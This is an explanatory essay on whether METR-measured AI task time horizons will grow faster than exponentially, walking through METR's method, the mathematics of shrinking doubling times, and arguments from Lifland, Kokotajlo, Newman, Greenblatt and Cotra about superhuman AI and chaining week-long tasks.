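# Will AI time horizons grow faster than exponentially without much more AI research labour?

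## Time horizons and what faster-than-exponential growth would mean

The time horizon of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the length of task it completes with a given probability, which is 50% unless stated otherwise. Task length is the working time a skilled person needs to complete the task. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a professional two hours, more often at shorter tasks and less often at longer ones. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the longest time horizon among AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

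Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. Researchers disagree about whether time horizons will keep growing this way or faster, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, and about what would cause the change. One possible cause is that AI systems take over more of the work of AI research and speed it up. Another is that a year-long task may not be much harder than a month-long one for an AI that can already do the month-long one. Later doublings would then take less research effort, whether people or AI systems did the research.

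### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. The 2025 paper used 170 from three collections: 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds, 97 software tasks that take one minute to thirty hours, and seven research problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours. In one of the shortest tasks, the model picks out the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor. A program scores every result.

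To measure how long the tasks take people, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them as fast as they could. The paper uses more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The human baseline for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts only, which is less affected by one very slow person than the ordinary average is (for times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five). For 21 tasks, METR had no human times, so its researchers estimated the length themselves.

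The people who did the tasks had the same instructions as the AI and no prior knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, according to the FAQ to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its current figures. Someone who knows the code is much quicker. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

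Next, the AI models attempt the same tasks. Each works inside a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and returns the results of its actions. The team behind the 2025 paper ran each model about eight times on each task and reduced every run to a success or a failure, using human performance as the threshold where a task had a graded score. For each model they then fitted a curve to the results:

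p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human baseline of the task and p is the model's probability of success. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises in an S shape from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is zero. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the model's record. When a task's length t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

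A model's chance of success falls more gradually with task length than the phrase "time horizon" suggests. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% time horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% one. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86 using natural logarithms. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours would then have an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task, a 36% chance of completing a four-hour task, and a 12% chance of completing a twenty-hour task.

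The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, whose time horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. People often mistake it for the length of time an AI can run unattended, but AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. The labour has to be serial, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or a thousand copies of a model could do them side by side. METR's example of a long task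 is debugging a complicated system, where each repair brings up a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

Finally, to estimate the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The individual estimates are very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. But a task set that is too easy or too hard shifts all the models' estimates up or down together, so the slope is less uncertain than any single point. The measure has other weaknesses, mainly that the tasks are tidier than most paid work and come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

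### The claim and its condition

The claim at issue is that time horizons could start to grow faster than exponentially within about five years, even without an enormous rise in AI research labour. The main argument for it is the conjecture that an AI that can do weeks of real work may need only modest changes before it can do years or decades of it. The conjecture concerns real work, so a model with a horizon of some weeks on METR's tests may not have reached the point where the conjecture applies. People who find the idea plausible tend to be more confident of it for AI research than for other kinds of work, partly because projects inside AI companies seldom last much more than a year and may divide easily into smaller pieces.

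The idea developed in the discussion that followed METR's paper. Five years from the paper's publication is March 2030, and five years from today is December 2031.

This kind of growth is called "inherent superexponential growth" because it would come from the relation between short and long tasks. The condition on labour distinguishes it from the feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which then do more research. That loop could make time horizons grow faster than exponentially even if each doubling were as hard as the last, because the amount of research labour would keep increasing.

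The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research has already begun to matter. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the doubling time of time horizons shortens because AI is speeding up research, that is not evidence that growth is inherently superexponential, however steep the curve.

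The condition "without much more AI research labour" rules out a large increase in that labour, whether from people or from machines. It allows companies to keep buying more computing power, and to keep hiring researchers and finding better methods at the usual rate. The condition probably won't hold in practice, since an AI able to do weeks of real work is itself a source of labour and companies will use it as one. The question still matters because the answer affects how much faster-than-exponential growth would depend on the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If later doublings are inherently easier, that effect would add to the loop's, whereas if they are not, such growth would depend entirely on the loop.

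A single drop in the doubling time does not show faster-than-exponential growth either, because that requires the doubling time to keep falling. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, describes two trends in METR's data, one with a doubling time of around seven months and another, from some point in 2024, with a doubling time of around 3.5 months. It links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Each trend is exponential, but with only a handful of models on each side of the change, it can be hard to tell this pattern from a doubling time that keeps falling.

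*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows what an inherent effect could look like in data. In METR's formula, every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from one day to two. Fithian dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for an AI. The conversion was close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model improving at a steady rate would cross the flat stretch quickly, and its time horizon would seem to leap. The claim of an inherent effect amounts to saying that there is another such stretch, perhaps an endless one, somewhere beyond a few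 weeks of work. Fithian's tasks were far too short to test this, but the result shows that equal multiples of human time need not be equally hard for an AI.

### Calendar time and effective compute

Most charts plot time horizons against calendar dates. Dates are easy to establish, and people who plan for the effects of AI want to know when things will happen. But dates are a poor choice for isolating an inherent effect, because progress in a given year depends on how much money, hardware and labour went into it.

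The alternative is effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. If a company trains its best model with four times as much computation as it used a year earlier, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

Suppose, with these invented figures, that the time horizon doubles every seven months. Effective compute, growing 12-fold a year, increases about 4.3-fold in that time, so each doubling requires a 4.3-fold increase. Then AI systems join the research staff and double the speed of algorithmic progress, which now contributes a factor of nine each year instead of three. Effective compute now grows 36-fold a year, so a 4.3-fold increase takes just under five months. The doubling time has dropped from seven months to about five,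 though each doubling still requires the same increase in effective compute. If the labour kept growing, the doubling time would keep falling, and the time horizon would curve upwards when plotted against dates but stay straight when plotted against effective compute.

With an inherent effect, each doubling of the time horizon takes a smaller increase in effective compute than the last. The first doubling might take a 4.3-fold increase, the next a 3.7-fold increase and the one after that a 3.2-fold increase, with each step a tenth smaller than the last on a logarithmic scale. If effective compute kept growing at a steady rate, the line would bend upwards on both charts.

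That proviso can also fail in the other direction. Kwa and colleagues say the trend could slow if computation cannot keep growing at its past rate, with better algorithms making up part of the loss. In that case, each doubling of the time horizon could take a smaller proportional increase in effective compute than the last, while effective compute grew slowly enough that the chart against dates showed only exponential growth, or less. So neither a straight line nor an upward curve against dates is enough to settle the claim. Effective compute is the better axis in principle, but nobody observes it directly. Researchers outside the companies have to estimate both the computation behind a model and how much its training methods contributed.

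### What shrinking doublings add up to

A simple formula covers both axes. Let T be the time that the next doubling takes, and let d, the doubling factor, be the cost of each doubling divided by the cost of the one before. The next doubling takes T, the one after it takes Td, then Td², and so on. Adding up n of them gives a geometric series:

T + Td + Td² + … + Tdⁿ⁻¹ = T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

When d is 1, every doubling takes T, so n doublings take nT and growth is exponential. When d is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, T/(1 − d).

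*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours among public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. From 27 hours, a work-year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away and a decade of work is 9.5. If the doubling time stays constant (d = 1), the horizon reaches a work-year in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028, and a decade of work in about 34 months. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last (d = 0.9), the horizon reaches a work-year in about 17 months and a decade of work in about 23, and it becomes infinite after 36 months, in November 2029. The table also covers a stronger acceleration, a slowdown, and shorter and longer tasks. It counts a work-month as 167 hours, as METR does.

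| Doubling factor d | Months to a work-month | Months to a work-year | Months to a work-decade | Months to a work-century | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (slowing) | 10 | 29 | 53 | 87 | never |
| 1 (exponential) | 9 | 22 | 34 | 46 | never |
| 0.9 | 9 | 17 | 23 | 27 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 13 | 16 | 17 | 18 |

The first column of results is nearly the same in every row, so it will be hard to settle the question soon by watching the data. Three doublings from now, the time horizon would be 216 hours, which takes 10.8 months to reach with exponential growth and 9.8 months with d = 0.9. New models appear at irregular intervals, and the uncertainty in each measurement is much larger than this one-month difference. The curves separate clearly only when horizons reach several months of work, which is much longer than the tasks METR has people do.

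The time until the horizon becomes infinite, T/(1 − d), does not depend on the present time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human baselines could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the true horizon today is 2.3 times lower than 27 hours, it reaches a work-year about four months later under exponential growth and about two months later at d = 0.9, but it becomes infinite on the same date. Changing d has a far larger effect. At d = 0.95 the horizon becomes infinite after 72 months, twice as long as at 0.9, and no measurement to date comes close to distinguishing those two values. METR's note on limitations gives an example from the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group to which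 Lifland and colleagues belong. In that model, changing this one parameter could move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

An infinite time horizon means that the model succeeds at least half the time at tasks of any length that skilled people can do. It does not mean unlimited intelligence. Growth can also be faster than exponential without the time horizon ever becoming infinite. The infinite value comes from assuming that d stays constant below 1 forever, and there is no particular reason why it should. It could be 0.9 for ten doublings and then return to 1. Or the doublings could take T, then T/2, then T/3 and so on, a series whose sum has no upper limit. Growth would then be faster than exponential throughout, but the time horizon would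 still be finite on every date.

Exponential growth at the present rate is already so fast that superexponential growth would make less practical difference than the word suggests. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, time horizons would double almost 17 times in 60 months, going from 27 hours to about 1,400 work-years by the end of 2031. If the current pace holds, the dispute is therefore only about when horizons of several years arrive. If each doubling instead took 90% as long as the one before (d = 0.9), a horizon of one work-year would arrive five months earlier, and a horizon of ten work-years nearly a year earlier.

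At the older pace of seven months per doubling, five years of steady growth would lead to a time horizon of about five work-years. Reaching a decade of work would take 67 months, which is outside the five-year window, but with d = 0.9 it would take 44 months. The older pace may also be closer to the right one for testing the claim. If AI systems doing research have helped bring the doubling time down to 3.6 months, the condition on labour excludes some of that gain, so the test should use a somewhat longer T than METR now measures.

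## The argument that a superhuman AI has no upper time limit

The simplest argument for faster-than-exponential growth starts from where AI may end up and works backwards:

1. One day there will be an AI that is better than skilled people at every task, however long the task is.
2. This AI will succeed at least half the time at tasks of any length, so its time horizon will be infinite.
3. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, because doubling a finite number any number of times gives another finite number.
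4. So at some point before this AI arrives, time horizons must grow faster than exponentially.

Kwa and colleagues made a version of this argument in the paper that introduced time horizons. They consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that succeeds at least X% of the time at any task skilled people can do, which by definition gives it an infinite X% time horizon. They write that if anyone ever builds such a system, the long-term trend will be faster than exponential, with an asymptote (a date at which the curve rises without limit) when it is deployed. This version requires an AI that succeeds often enough at everything skilled people can do, but not one that is better than them. The paper's own forecast simply extends the exponential trend.

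Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, gave a more intuitive version in March 2025. His example was an AI that almost never fails at tasks that take a professional ten years, but cannot do tasks that take 160 years. On an exponential trend, reaching 160 years would take four more doublings, or perhaps another two years. Kokotajlo found this hard to believe and expected that at some point an AI would jump from very long tasks to tasks of any length. He suggested that each doubling might take a tenth less time than the last, although that number does not follow from the thought experiment.

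Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, gave a fuller version of the argument in episode *50* of AXRP, Daniel Filan's interview podcast on AI safety research. AI models do worse on longer tasks, and Lifland thinks one reason may be that they are worse than people at noticing their mistakes, breaking a problem down and changing approach when they are stuck. People are imperfect at this too, so once AIs are better at it than people, their advantage should grow with the length of the task. Lifland also argues more simply that there will eventually be an AI strongly favoured to finish essentially any task before the best person in the world, and that it would succeed nearly every time at every task length.

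### How the success curve would have to change

Lifland expects the curve of success rate against task length to flatten gradually, until it stays above 50% or 80% at every length and the time horizon is infinite. In METR's formula, β is the steepness of this curve. While β is above zero, success on very long tasks falls towards zero, so the horizon is finite. The horizon becomes infinite when β reaches zero, provided the model's success rate is above 50%.

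The table starts with a model that has a time horizon of 27 hours and a β of 0.86, and which completes 94% of one-hour tasks. It keeps that success rate fixed and lowers β along two invented paths. On the first path, β falls by the same amount at every step. On the second, it falls to a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of its starting value.

| Step | β, equal falls | Time horizon | β, shrinking falls | Time horizon |
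|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.86 | 27 hours | 0.86 | 27 hours |
| 1 | 0.65 | 81 hours | 0.43 | 729 hours |
| 2 | 0.43 | 729 hours | 0.29 | 10 work-years |
| 3 | 0.22 | 266 work-years | 0.22 | 266 work-years |
| 4 | 0 | infinite | 0.17 | 7,200 work-years |

With the equal falls, the horizon grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite at the fourth step. With the shrinking falls, the horizon is multiplied by 27 at each step, which is ordinary exponential growth, even though the curve flattens throughout. So although Lifland's account predicts a flattening curve, observing one would not be enough to confirm the account.

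Flattening would at least be visible, because it would widen the gap between a model's 50% and 80% time horizons. With β at 0.86, the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon. If β halved, it would be 25 times as long. Kwa and colleagues found that from 2019 to early 2025 the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so the gap barely changed. Lifland acknowledges that the flattening may not have begun. The test is weak, however, because METR fits a single two-parameter curve to all of a model's results, which could hide an improvement on the longest tasks alone.

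### Whether a superhuman AI needs an infinite horizon

Some critics doubt that even a superintelligence would have an infinite time horizon. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous writer titotal (2025) considered tasks that would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years, with full internet access but no help from other people or from AI. An AI that completed such tasks 80% of the time would have a thousand-year horizon and would already be a superintelligence, so titotal saw no reason for horizons to rise to infinity.

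The usual reply is that the AI gets time in proportion to the person's. If the graduate has a thousand years, the AI also has a very long time, and it need only match the graduate. Anyone who thinks AI can match people at all kinds of work should therefore expect it to match them on tasks of every length. This is a fair answer, but it only requires the AI to keep going as well as a person does, so the AI might be no cleverer than a person.

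The end of the curve is also hard to take literally. With the figures used earlier (27 hours now, 3.6 months for the next doubling, and each doubling taking 90% as long as the last), the horizon would be about a billion billion work-years one day before it became infinite. An unlimited number of doublings would have to happen within that last day. Companies do not train new models that fast, so in practice the horizon would be finite for one model and infinite for the next.

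An AI could also be superhuman by any ordinary standard and still have a finite time horizon. For example, it might succeed half the time at tasks that take a million work-years and less often at longer ones. No project people have ever undertaken would come near that limit. Exponential growth is enough to produce such an AI. Going from 27 hours to a million work-years would take 26 doublings, which is just under eight years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and about fifteen years if it doubles every seven months.

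Mistakes could keep the horizon finite as well. A task may take people a long time because the solution is hard to see or because there are many steps, and METR's eight-hour tasks are harder and have more steps than its three-second ones. A clever enough AI might see the solution to anything people can solve. But if every hour of work carries a small risk of a mistake that the AI never repairs, its chance of success still falls towards zero as tasks get longer. With a risk of one in a thousand per hour, the 50% time horizon is about 690 hours. Halving the risk doubles the horizon, but the horizon is infinite only if the risk is zero. So the argument is more convincing if AI fails at long tasks because they are difficult than if it fails because mistakes accumulate.

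### Human times that leave out the failures

People make irreparable mistakes too, but METR's measure does not count these against them, because the human baseline uses only successful attempts. On its main collection of software tasks, METR kept 286 of about 460 attempts and discarded failures, attempts that broke the rules, and attempts at tasks outside the final set.

METR has good reasons for leaving out failed attempts. METR researcher David Rein explained in AXRP's *47* (2026) that a failure is often weak evidence about the task. METR may have picked someone who had never used a crucial tool, or the person may have got bored, or given up early to move on to tasks with a better chance of a bonus. But METR notes that its measured task lengths would go up if it treated each failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it.

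METR's rule measures a task's length using only the people who complete it. Estimates for tasks of a few hours can be adjusted for this, but for tasks of many years it changes what the length means. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work, so the rule makes the proof a seven-year task, even though skilled mathematicians had failed at it for more than three centuries. If most people who attempt a task never finish it, the task has no typical completion time, and the measured length describes only the few who succeeded.

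An AI could therefore be better than any person at ten-year tasks and still complete fewer than half of them, which would make its time horizon finite. Filan gave Lifland a similar example. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task in an hour, and an AI succeeds at such tasks 30% of the time. The AI is 3,000 times as likely to succeed as a randomly chosen person, but its 50% time horizon on those tasks is less than an hour. So the argument has to assume both that the AI is better than people and that it succeeds more than half the time.

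Lifland agreed that the definition has odd consequences and offered another. His version considers a typical person who does the task and assumes they will always finish eventually, since with unlimited time they could try every possible strategy. He also pointed out that METR had not in practice seen large numbers of people fail. His definition fixes the argument, but nobody can observe how long a person would take if they never gave up, and the trend that forecasters extrapolate is based on METR's rule.

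The dispute about this step is largely about how to define the time horizon. If it measures how an AI compares with people given the same task and proportionate time, it must become infinite once the AI is at least as good as people at tasks of every length. The horizon could instead measure which tasks the AI can do at all. In that case the best people already have some unknown finite horizon, and the AI's horizon could keep growing exponentially forever.

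Even on the first definition, the time horizon could become infinite without a sudden jump in ability, because human time is a useful scale only while machines are worse than people. Suppose someone had tracked chess computers by how long a grandmaster must think to beat the best of them. The figure would have risen steadily for years and become infinite soon after 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A direct measure of playing strength would have shown no such jump.

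### An infinite horizon with no date

Even if a superhuman AI would have an infinite time horizon, the argument assumes that such an AI will arrive. Exponential growth can never reach an infinite horizon, from which one could conclude either that growth will speed up or that the present path does not lead to a superhuman AI. The mathematics does not show which is more likely.

For the same reason, the argument gives no one a reason to expect AGI sooner. Someone who thought exponential growth would be enough to reach AGI has learned that faster growth is needed, and should, if anything, expect AGI later. The argument adds nothing new for someone who was already sure that AGI was coming and that reaching it would take faster-than-exponential growth.

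When an AI with an infinite time horizon arrives, the effective compute behind it will be finite. Time horizons will then have doubled infinitely many times over a finite increase in effective compute, which is possible only if later doublings needed less of it than earlier ones. This is true whether people or AI systems did the research, so the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research could not be the whole explanation for faster-than-exponential growth. But the doublings that need less compute might all come in the final step, between the last model with a finite horizon and the first with an infinite one.

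Time horizons could double every 3.6 months until the end of 2031, and a single later model could then succeed at tasks of any length. In that case, the argument would be correct, but growth would not have become faster than exponential within five years. Lifland thinks such a sudden change would be strange and that growth would probably accelerate first. He may be right, but this is a further assumption about how AI improves.

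In its note on limitations, METR similarly calls the infinite-horizon argument a good one and accepts that growth will eventually be superexponential, but says there is little data on how sharply it will accelerate.

Filan asked Lifland why the curve should go to infinity in 2027, as it does in *AI 2027*, and not in 2053. Lifland said the difficulty of setting the curve's shape was one of the method's two biggest limitations. The team chose a doubling factor of 0.9 for the original model because it seemed roughly reasonable. For the later model, Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of various jumps in task length, without looking at what his answers implied, and then chose the factor that fitted them best. He gave some weight to matching past data, though he said his belief in eventual superexponential growth hardly depends on it. When Filan suggested that someone with other intuitions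 could match the same data and put the infinite horizon in 2045, Lifland replied that forecasts would have to rely on intuition until people agreed on a trend to extrapolate. His own estimates came mostly from a separate idea, that very long tasks require few skills that long tasks don't already require.

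## The argument that years of work need few skills beyond weeks of work

Lifland compares two fivefold increases in task length, from one minute to five minutes and from 100 years to 500 years. On AXRP, Lifland said that the first involves learning a great many separate skills, while the second involves hardly any. An AI that can carry a project through 100 years can already make plans and recover from mistakes, and it would only have to do so slightly better. If later doublings need less new learning, they should also need smaller increases in effective compute, and the doubling factor d would be below 1. This argument does not depend on AI ever becoming superhuman.

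Three claims support this idea, and each could be true without the others. The first is that every doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. The second is that learning a few general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, makes long work possible for an AI. The third is that a year of work is little more than fifty week-long pieces, so an AI that can do the pieces can do the year by completing them one after another.

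### Fewer new skills with each doubling

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* (2025) makes Lifland's comparison with larger steps. It claims that going from one second to one day takes more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, although both multiply the task length by roughly 100,000. It points out that a good programmer can write both short and long programs, while a poor one can write neither. So the length of a task seems to matter less for people than how well they know the work.

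Lifland admits that he has not found a rigorous way to state the idea. It is unclear what counts as one skill, and even a few new skills could take a lot of training to learn. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* attributes AI models' weakness on long tasks to their training. Short tasks are easier for developers to make, and a model can practise more of them within a fixed computing budget. No company can, for example, have a model practise founding a business a billion times.

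If a model can learn to do tasks of a given length only by practising at that length, and always needs the same number of attempts, then doubling the length doubles the computation needed, however long the tasks already are. This gives ordinary exponential growth, with d equal to 1. Growth is faster only if the model needs fewer attempts as tasks get longer. This would happen if most of what it learned from month-long tasks carried over to year-long ones.

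Steve Newman, one of the three programmers who built the word processor that became Google Docs, expects skill at short projects to carry over less to long ones. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, on the blog Second Thoughts, he compares that project with a much larger one. The first version of the word processor, Writely, took three people about four months, or one person-year. They could keep the whole system in their heads, and they fixed problems as they came up without worrying much about the long term.

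Newman's later company, Scalyr, spent ten years and about 100 person-years on a system for analysing the records that web applications produce. The system ran on thousands of servers, so fixing faults one at a time would have been hopeless. Engineers had to find patterns across a month of incidents and then find one change that would remove a whole category of faults. Midway through, the largest customer left, and the company spent months choosing a new direction and then years pursuing it. Newman says he could not have done this in 2005, and that the habits that worked for Writely would often have hindered him.

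His experience is good evidence that larger projects need new skills. But Lifland claims only that the same proportional increase in size adds fewer new skills for large projects than for short tasks. Going from one person-year to 100 is a hundredfold increase, and so is going from a three-second task to a five-minute one. Nobody has counted the new skills in either step. Newman learned what he needed within a few years, at Google and then at Scalyr, which suggests that someone who keeps learning on the job can pick up the extra skills. He pointed out that the AI models of the time did not learn in this way.

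Newman takes 100 person-years as the scale at which AI could fully automate software engineering. He calculated that models would reach a 50% success rate at that scale around the beginning of 2035 if horizons started at two hours in 2025 and doubled every seven months. Steady exponential growth from 27 hours, with a doubling every 3.6 months, would reach the same scale in the autumn of 2030. Even if he is right that long projects stay hard, his date may be several years too late.

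Sorting the reasons why models fail at day-long, week-long and month-long tasks could help test the claim about skills. If each doubling needs fewer new skills, models should fail at month-long tasks mostly for the same reasons they fail at week-long ones. If Newman is right, new kinds of failure will keep appearing as tasks get longer, such as repairing a hundred incidents without looking for their common cause. A statistical estimate of how difficulty rises with length, like Fithian's, could also help if it included much longer tasks.

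### Planning and correcting errors

The claim about general skills is more specific about what an AI lacks. *Beyond The Last Horizon* uses the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who took Facebook from a dormitory room to a global company over twenty years. He wrote the website, then raised money, then hired people, and when something failed he reconsidered and tried something else. On this account, he relied on a handful of abilities, including memory, organisation, planning and learning new skills as needed, and never needed a separate skill for working on a twenty-year task.

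According to Lifland, Kokotajlo thought in early 2024 that models were already very good at most things other than working through long sequences of steps. A few more orders of magnitude of training aimed at that weakness might fix it. If so, time horizons might grow at an ordinary pace until models learned the missing skills, and then leap. A constant d of 0.9 would describe such a path poorly, and the trend beforehand would give little warning of the leap.

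Error correction is the skill most clearly connected to task length, because mistakes that an AI repairs do not pile up. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that error correction has already made time horizons grow superexponentially for one class of software engineering (SWE) tasks, those that need few new ideas and whose results are quick and cheap to check. The AI writes a set of tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats, so a bad decision usually delays the project rather than ruining it.

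In these tasks, however, the AI relies heavily on tests to find its mistakes. Without a test, it has to use its own judgement to recognise a poor choice, and Greenblatt found the judgement of early-2026 models quite bad in many areas. He thought it was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act on their own, and that it did not carry over well from one field to another. This counts against the claim, since a general skill should carry over. The claim would have better support if a model trained on long software projects then did much better at long projects in, say, law or biology. If models improve at long projects only in the fields where companies train them for such work, the skills are not very general.

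### What a work trial shows

Hiring seems to offer evidence that long work needs few extra skills. Employers often give candidates a work trial of about a week for a job that may last years. People who do well for a week tend to do well for months, so perhaps an AI that can do the trial can also do the job.

So far, AI models can pass the work trials for many jobs, but they usually can't do the jobs themselves. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* (2025) raised a similar puzzle about shorter work. Models could then do roughly hour-long tasks on METR's tests half the time, and most emails take less than an hour to write, yet writing emails remained a large part of many people's working lives. Some of the gap might have come from people underusing AI.

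A work trial is useful for people because it only has to reveal the differences between them. Almost every candidate can remember last month, learn how the employer does things and notice when a project has gone badly off course, so the trial does not need to test these abilities. An AI can pass because it is fast and knows a lot, yet still lack some of them. Short intelligence tests are misleading about AIs for the same reason. Even people seem to need some practice at long projects, as students who have written only short essays often struggle with their first long research project.

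The analogy is therefore weak evidence about AI, but models might still lack only a few of the skills that long work needs. If they acquire those skills, success in a week-long trial should begin to predict success in the job, as it does for people.

### Chaining weeks into years

Chaining could work even if AI models learned no new skills for long projects. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. An hour of debugging one failing test is almost impossible to share, because each step depends on the result of the last. A simple browser game takes about a day to build, and its parts affect one another so much that one person would probably finish soonest alone. But several people can finish a month-long project faster than one, and teams nearly always break projects of several years into milestones.

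Cotra compares a long software project to a school arithmetic test of 100 questions, which is really 100 thirty-second tasks. If the comparison held completely, AIs that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Some AIs would manage and assign the work, and others would do it and keep records. Cotra doubts this will fully work, but thinks it might work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

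A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that most tasks would divide into eight-hour pieces. Public models now have 50% horizons well beyond eight hours, but this does not refute the guess, because the pieces must also succeed reliably. On the curve used earlier, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes only about 74% of eight-hour tasks, so a long project would contain many failed pieces that some other part of the system would have to catch.

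A project that divides so easily may also not count as a long task, because METR intends the time horizon to count only serial labour. In practice, though, METR times one person working alone. Cotra says that for tasks of up to about 20 hours, a large team would need nearly as long as one person. For longer tasks, a team could be much faster. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested that the time a team needs might be the better measure of difficulty. If so, horizons measured in solo time should start to grow superexponentially at around the lengths models have now reached.

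That conclusion depends on how team time and solo time diverge. If team time beyond 20 hours grew only as the square root of solo time, each doubling of an AI's horizon in team time would quadruple its horizon in solo time. The doubling time in solo time would halve once, but growth would still be exponential. If team time instead levelled off at 80 hours, however large the project, an AI that reached 80 hours of team time could do projects of any length. The relationship probably varies by type of work. Cotra gives the example of a mathematician struggling with one hard conjecture, which might really take a year.

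### What a chain of week-long pieces requires

Cotra suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers with no view of the whole might itself be a two-month task. If planning always took a third of the project, an AI with a one-month horizon could manage three-month projects but not six-month ones. Chaining would then triple its horizon, a one-time gain of about 1.6 doublings, and growth would continue at the old rate. Growth would become faster than exponential only if planning took a smaller share of longer projects or the AI could divide the planning too.

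The workers also have to pass on what they learn. Newman says that he understands the problem slightly better after finishing each part of a large program, and that twenty small hints from different parts may eventually lead him to rethink the whole design. If a separate AI does each part and then loses its memory, nobody puts the hints together. Written records can replace some of this memory. Greenblatt thinks AIs are already far better than people at absorbing a complicated situation from clear notes, and they are cheap and patient enough to write many more notes than a human team would. Whether the notes are enough depends on whether the workers recognise which details will matter later.

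A chain can also continue in the wrong direction for a long time. When Greenblatt had AI agents work on large projects in early 2026, they often made mistakes that were obvious to a person who knew little about the project, partly because they lost sight of its larger purpose. He expected fifteen minutes of human advice every day or so to help a great deal. People who can see the whole project may therefore be doing a small but essential part of the work, which an AI would have to do in a fully automated chain.

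Some decisions cannot be checked until much later. Scalyr staked several years of work on the belief that fast, cheap processing was its main advantage. Its engineers tried to identify the assumptions behind the plan and test them early, and that work is hard to reduce to a week-long assignment. An AI that works for a week and then hands over to another does not see how such decisions turn out.

AI research may be easier than most work to split into a chain of shorter tasks. A language-model researcher who commented on Newman's essay said that projects in the field average three or four months and rarely exceed nine, and that the longer ones are easy to divide. But Newman quotes Nathan Lambert, who also trains language models, describing how the work has become more entangled. Around the launch of ChatGPT, the later stages of training consisted of two or three well-separated steps. By 2025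 they involved many intermediate models that teams combined and reworked, and Lambert spent much of his time looking for problems before they delayed everyone.

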